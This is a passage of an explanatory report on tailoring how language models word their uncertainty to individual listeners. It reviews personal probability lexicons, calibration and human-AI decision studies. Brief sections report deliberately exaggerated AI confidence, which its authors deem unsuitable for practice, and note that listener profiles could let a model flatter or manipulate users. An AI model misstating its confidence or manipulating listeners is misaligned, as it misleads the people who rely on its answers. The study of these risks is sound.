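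### Asking each listener

A personal lexicon can remove much more of the variance, but only the part that comes from lasting habits. In the earlier example for "likely", the standard deviation was 13 points, and a person's answers on two occasions had a correlation r of 0.7. Even perfect knowledge of each person's habits still left a typical error of about 7 points.

The model won't know those habits perfectly after one question. If a listener says that "likely" means 90% and the group average is 73%, the best linear prediction of that person's next reading moves only part of the way towards the answer:

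$$\hat m = \bar m + r\,(\text{answer}-\bar m) = 73 + 0.7\times 17 \approx 85$$

The table shows the typical error that remains, assuming that the model always has a word with the predicted value it needs.

| What the model knows about the listener | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| The group average only | 13.0 |
| One answer about the word | 9.3 |
| Three answers, given on different occasions | 8.1 |
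| The listener's lasting habit exactly | 7.1 |

Under these assumptions, a single question gives almost two thirds of the possible improvement. But the result depends on r, which is assumed here. If r were 0.4, a model that took each answer at face value would have a typical error of 14.2 points, which is worse than ignoring the answer. Moving only 40% of the way towards the answer would reduce the error to 11.9.

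A listener's lasting habits may also change over weeks, as they do for words like "most" and "many", so the model would have to ask again from time to time.

### Translating between two people's vocabularies

Psychologists have tested personal lexicons on pairs of people. In three studies, Karelitz and Budescu (2004), in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, converted one person's probability phrases into another's, and the conversion significantly reduced communication errors in all three. Budescu and Karelitz (2003), in *Inter-personal Communication of Precise and Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, describe the method and summarise four experiments with 128 students.

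In most cases, each student first chose 5 to 11 phrases that they normally used and that covered the whole probability scale. They then rated how well each phrase fitted 11 probabilities from 0 to 1, which gave a membership function for every phrase. Finally, they judged the chance that a dart would hit the shaded part of each circular target, sometimes with a number and sometimes with one of their own phrases.

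To translate a speaker's phrase, the program finds the listener's phrase with the most similar curve. It measures the distance between two curves μ₁ and μ₂ either by the area between them or by the distance between their peaks π₁ and π₂:

$$d_{\text{area}}=\int_0^1|\mu_1(p)-\mu_2(p)|\,dp,\qquad d_{\text{peak}}=|\pi_1-\pi_2|$$

For example, suppose the speaker's "likely" peaks at 0.70 and the listener's list includes "probable", with a peak at 0.60, and "good chance", with a peak at 0.72. The peak rule translates "likely" as "good chance".

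Budescu and Karelitz measured success by how often a translated phrase matched the one the listener had chosen for the same target. The table gives the averages over all pairs of people. The final experiment paired speakers of different languages, and its figure without help comes from the participants' own translations into English.

| Experiment | Pairs | No translation | Area rule | Peak rule | Both used numbers |
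|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 86 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 4 (across languages) | 509 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Translation raised agreement four- to ninefold, but this overstates how much it improved understanding. Two people who say "likely" and "good chance" for the same target count as disagreeing, even if they would understand each other perfectly. Translation also always produces a phrase from the listener's list. If that list has eight phrases, a random choice would match one time in eight, or 0.125, which is more than double the agreement without help. The translation rules did better than random choice and came fairly close to the agreement people reached with numbers.

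The peak rule did about as well as the area rule, so a system might need only a single best value for each phrase instead of a full curve. Full curves take 11 ratings per phrase, or 88 for a list of eight, whereas single values would take only eight questions. Budescu and Karelitz didn't test this shortcut, because they took the peaks from full curves.

A language model starts with a number and must convert it into the phrase the listener would use. Budescu and Karelitz also tested this conversion from number to phrase, by predicting that a student would describe a probability with the phrase whose curve was highest at that probability. For 59.7% of the numbers students gave, the prediction matched at least one of the phrases they had used for the same targets. The success rate was 75% or more for about 23% of the students but 40% or less for 25%, so a personal lexicon would have been unreliable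 for a quarter of them.

The experiments used targets that everyone could see in the same way. Budescu and Karelitz note that anti-smoking activists and tobacco lobbyists might read the same study of second-hand smoke and still disagree about the probability of harm, because they started with different beliefs and trust the data to different degrees. With translation, each side can learn what the other meant by "likely", but this can't settle their disagreement. At the time, Budescu and Karelitz had also not tested whether translation led to better decisions.

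### Learning from what a listener does

Instead of asking people how they decode a hedge, a model could infer it from what they do after reading one, but actions are hard to interpret. Suppose the designer prints the poster after reading "quite likely". If a reprint costs 100 euros and a phone call 20, the designer probably decoded the phrase as more than 0.80. If a reprint costs only 50 euros, printing is worthwhile at any probability above 0.60, so a reading of 0.75 would explain the same action. The designer may also have known the date already. Inferring how someone decoded the phrase therefore requires knowing the costs and what the person believed beforehand.

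Listeners may also change how they interpret a model's confidence while the model is learning about them. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studies how people interpret an AI's confidence values over 50 trials. At first, they expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence, and their expectations changed with experience. When the experimenters reversed the scale, so that high confidence went with low accuracy, people adjusted only partly on average, and individuals differed substantially.

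If a model changes its wording for a listener who is adapting to its old wording, each can end up adjusting to habits the other no longer has. A model could prevent this by learning a lexicon early and then changing it rarely.

### A number beside the word

Printing a number next to an uncertainty word requires no knowledge of the listener, and it works for many readers at once because everyone sees the same number. In an experiment by Wintle and colleagues, printed ranges improved understanding more than links or pop-ups did.

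People don't use numbers identically, though. Budescu and Karelitz compared the numbers that students gave for the dart targets with the true probabilities P, using the model

$$\log\frac{\text{judged}}{1-\text{judged}}=\alpha\,\log\frac{P}{1-P}+\text{random error}$$

An α of 1 means no systematic distortion, and a lower value means the person's numbers are too close to 50%. Someone with an α of 0.8 describes a 90% chance as about 85%. Half of the 128 students had values between 0.55 and 0.98, and another 35% had values of almost exactly 1. These differences were stable in the two experiments that repeated the task. But the students were estimating shaded areas, and people who misjudge an area may still understand a printed "90%" correctly.

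Listeners therefore probably disagree much less about numbers than about words. The main reasons to personalise words are that some people prefer them to numbers and that a percentage after every claim would make ordinary conversation awkward.

### Changing the style without changing the meaning

Personalisation can mean changing either the style of an answer or the probability that the listener decodes from it. A model might write "I'd say 1908, though I'm not certain" to a friend and "The available evidence favours 1908" to a curator. Liu and colleagues' rewriting step can make such changes after the model has fixed its confidence. The style change is harmless only if both readers decode about the same probability. This needs to be measured, because length and grammatical person also affect how confident an answer sounds.

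Current models don't reliably keep their hedges equally informative when a prompt changes their relationship with the listener. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different social settings. In one, the model played an employee who wanted to impress a boss, and in another, a suspect trying to dispel an interrogator's suspicion. When a citizen addressed a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers, whereas in a neutral setting most used only one of these or neither. How well the hedges and numbers matched accuracy also varied drastically between settings.

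Ulmer and colleagues nevertheless recommend personalising uncertainty. They argue that people with different tolerances for risk act differently on the same hedged answer, so models should adapt to each user's past actions and prior knowledge. They also want models to use similar expressions for similarly likely events in every conversation, as individual people tend to do. A model can follow both recommendations if it keeps a stable vocabulary for each listener, but not if it chooses a new one for every conversation.

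Risk tolerance is a weaker reason to change the decoded probability than Ulmer and colleagues suggest. Suppose a reprint costs one designer 100 euros and another 200, while a phone call costs each of them 20. The first should print if a date has more than an 80% chance of being right, and the second if it has more than a 90% chance. At 85%, the same accurate message lets the first print and the second phone. If the model uses more doubtful wording for the second designer because she is more cautious, she may apply the same caution again and phone even when the chance is 95%. The model can still use her costs to decide which distinctions matter, for example by using clearly different words just below and just above 90%.

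Ulmer and colleagues argue for personalisation but do not test it. Karelitz and Budescu tested personal lexicons, but before language models existed to use them. In 2026, Warren and colleagues compared words with percentages in chatbot answers, but assigned the formats without regard to how each person interprets them. A direct test would randomly give users of the same model either a shared lexicon or their own, then compare the probabilities they decode and the decisions they make.

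### Whether to match the model's confidence at all

So far, the aim has been to make the probability listeners decode equal the model's confidence. But people who decode advice correctly may still give it too little weight. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried to correct for this by making an AI's stated confidence too high.

They used four tasks with 32 two-way choices each. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photo, sarcasm in online comments or a person's income level. They answered each question on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice as a mark on the same scale, and could then move their answer. The "AI" advice was the average response of an earlier group of people, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

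Participants changed their answers only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one small neural network to predict whether someone would respond to the advice and another to predict how far they would move. They then used these networks to find the transformation of the AI's confidence that should lead to the best final answers. If p is the AI's confidence in its recommended answer and q is the confidence people see, the transformation is

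$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\alpha\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta$$

With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence stays the same. With α = 1 and β = 1, values chosen here for illustration, 0.60 becomes 0.80, and all advice appears with a confidence of at least 0.73. The fitted curve also had a large β, so even weak advice looked fairly confident.

In new experiments with 50 Americans per task, this exaggerated confidence increased accuracy on nearly all tasks. It also raised accuracy in Britain, by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities compared with the original advice. The improvement was statistically significant when Vodrahalli and colleagues combined the data from both countries.

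The advice was more accurate than the people who received it, so anything that made them follow it more was likely to help. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people in the first round of data collection were right 64% of the time on their own. With the less accurate AI in Li and colleagues' experiment, overconfidence reduced the benefit instead.

The exaggeration would also harm anyone who used the number to make their own decision. With the illustrative values above, a date with a 65% chance of being right would appear as 83%. The designer would print it at an average cost of 35 euros instead of making a phone call that costs 20. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead the user and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. They gave participants no feedback on individual answers, so participants had little chance to notice the exaggeration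 and discount it. The title of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that the idea is still current.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used one transformation for everybody. They note that if one knew perfectly how a particular person uses advice, one could correct for that person's biases exactly, which might mean understating confidence for some people and overstating it for others. This would personalise the final belief instead of the decoded meaning. The model's words would then be accurate only for someone with the expected bias, and a user who corrected that bias would end up with a wrong belief.

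### Taking account of what the listener already believes

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even perfectly calibrated confidence can prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions. A sensible person here is one who never becomes less willing to act when the AI's confidence or their own rises. Neither a better lexicon nor exaggeration solves this problem.

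Suppose the designer already has a date in mind and is either doubtful or fairly sure about it, and the model then gives the same date with a confidence of 0.70 or 0.80. The four combinations are equally common, and the table shows how often the date is right in each. (The figures are invented.)

| | Model's confidence 0.70 | Model's confidence 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer doubtful | 0.85 | 0.60 |
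| Designer fairly sure | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since its columns average 0.70 and 0.80. The designer's feeling is informative too, since the rows average 0.725 and 0.775. But the best policy is to print in the top left and bottom right cells and phone in the other two, which costs 13.75 euros on average. No sensible designer would do this, because it means printing when the model and the designer are both less confident but phoning when the model becomes more confident. The best policy that never switches from printing to phoning as confidence rises is to print only in the bottom right cell, which costs 15 euros on average.

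Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence aligned with a person's if accuracy never falls when either or both confidence levels rise. They show that a sensible policy can then be optimal, or close to optimal if the alignment is only approximate. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the doubtful designer would get a confidence of 0.85 or 0.60 from the model, and the fairly sure designer would get 0.55 or 1.00. Either designer could then print whenever the model's confidence is above 0.80, which lowers the cost to 13.75 euros.

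This adapts the model's confidence before it chooses any words. It also addresses the earlier problem that the model and the listener may or may not share evidence, because the new values already include what the designer's feeling reveals about the date. The model would need to ask how sure the designer was before answering, and then say what its confidence includes, because a designer who didn't know this might count the feeling twice.

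### The card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested alignment with 703 people in an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile and said how confident they were that it was red. The game then showed them the AI's confidence as a number and let them change both answers.

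Three groups of about 100 people had the same perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied the alignment by changing how well the visible cards represented the pile. The share of red cards on display tended to be too close to the AI's confidence in the low-alignment group and too far from it in one high-alignment group. The other high-alignment group saw a fair sample. A fourth group saw the same kind of cards as the low-alignment group, but the researchers had realigned its AI by multicalibration, using data from another 302 people.

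The maximum alignment error is the largest drop in the chance of red when moving from one pair of confidence values to another in which neither value is lower. In the designer's table, the equivalent figure is 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30.

| Group | Maximum alignment error | Average alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Low alignment | 0.20 | 0.0069 |
| High alignment, cards biased away from the AI | 0.10 | 0.0007 |
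| High alignment, fair cards | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| Low alignment, then realigned | 0.12 | 0.0024 |

When people's first guess wasn't the majority colour in the pile, those in the high-alignment groups switched to it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the low-alignment group. Alignment may not be the only cause. The game produced low alignment by making the visible cards resemble the AI's confidence, so the AI more often agreed with a wrong first guess and gave people no reason to switch.

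The realigned group is a fairer comparison because its members saw the same kind of cards as the low-alignment group. Their final guesses were only about 2 percentage points better. The evidence for this improvement was decisive when the first guess was good but weak when it was bad. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from more complete realignment, which would need more data or finer confidence levels.

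*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can make the best decision policy quicker to learn, which is a theoretical reason to expect more benefit over time. But both the game and the theory use numbers. With words, people would interpret "likely" differently, which would add further error and might easily hide a gain of 2 points.

### Objections to personal lexicons

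A model that knows how each word affects a listener could use this knowledge to please or manipulate them. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that a user's uncertainty already influences a language model's uncertainty. In Cheng and colleagues' simulated trials, speakers trained with varied listeners became more persuasive.

A partial safeguard is to estimate the confidence before the system receives the listener's profile, and to use the profile only to choose the words. The developer should reward the word choice by how close the decoded probability is to that confidence, not by whether the listener liked the answer. This keeps a well-designed system from drifting towards flattery, but it can't stop a developer from using the same profile to persuade people. It also rules out the kind of realignment used in the card game, where the person's own confidence has to affect the confidence value.

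Wording chosen for one listener can mislead other people who read it later. A designer for whom "almost certain" means 0.75 may forward the model's answer to a colleague for whom it means 0.95. The earlier figures for "likely" give a rough idea of the effect. Compared with a word chosen for the average listener, wording based on perfect knowledge of the designer's habits reduces the designer's typical error from 13 points to 7. It raises the colleague's from 13 to 17, because that error now reflects the designer's habits as well as the colleague's own. Personal wording has a lower average squared error only if the intended listener accounts for more than half of the readings. Reports, emails and web pages should therefore use shared meanings, and a private chat could include a number that stays with the text when someone copies it.

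**Privacy.** A record of how someone interprets probability words might give clues to their first language or their skill with numbers. But the record can be small (eight phrases need only eight values), and a program could store it on the user's device. Inferring the values from behaviour is more intrusive because the system has to record what people do after reading its answers, and often what is at stake for them.

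A quarter of Budescu and Karelitz's participants had curves that predicted their own choice of words poorly. For such people, a personal lexicon could be worse than a shared one if the system took their answers literally. Adjusting the group average only part of the way towards each person's answers reduces this problem. The system could also ask a few questions twice and keep the shared lexicon for anyone whose answers differ widely between the two times.

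Adapting the wording to each listener makes a model harder to audit. If the same confidence becomes "likely" for one person and "very likely" for another, an outside examiner can't check the model by counting how often its "likely" claims are true. The developer would have to store the model's confidence and the version of the lexicon with every answer, so that the examiner could compare the confidence with the truth and the wording with the lexicon. Someone would still have to ask a sample of users which probabilities they decoded to find out whether the lexicon matches what listeners understand.
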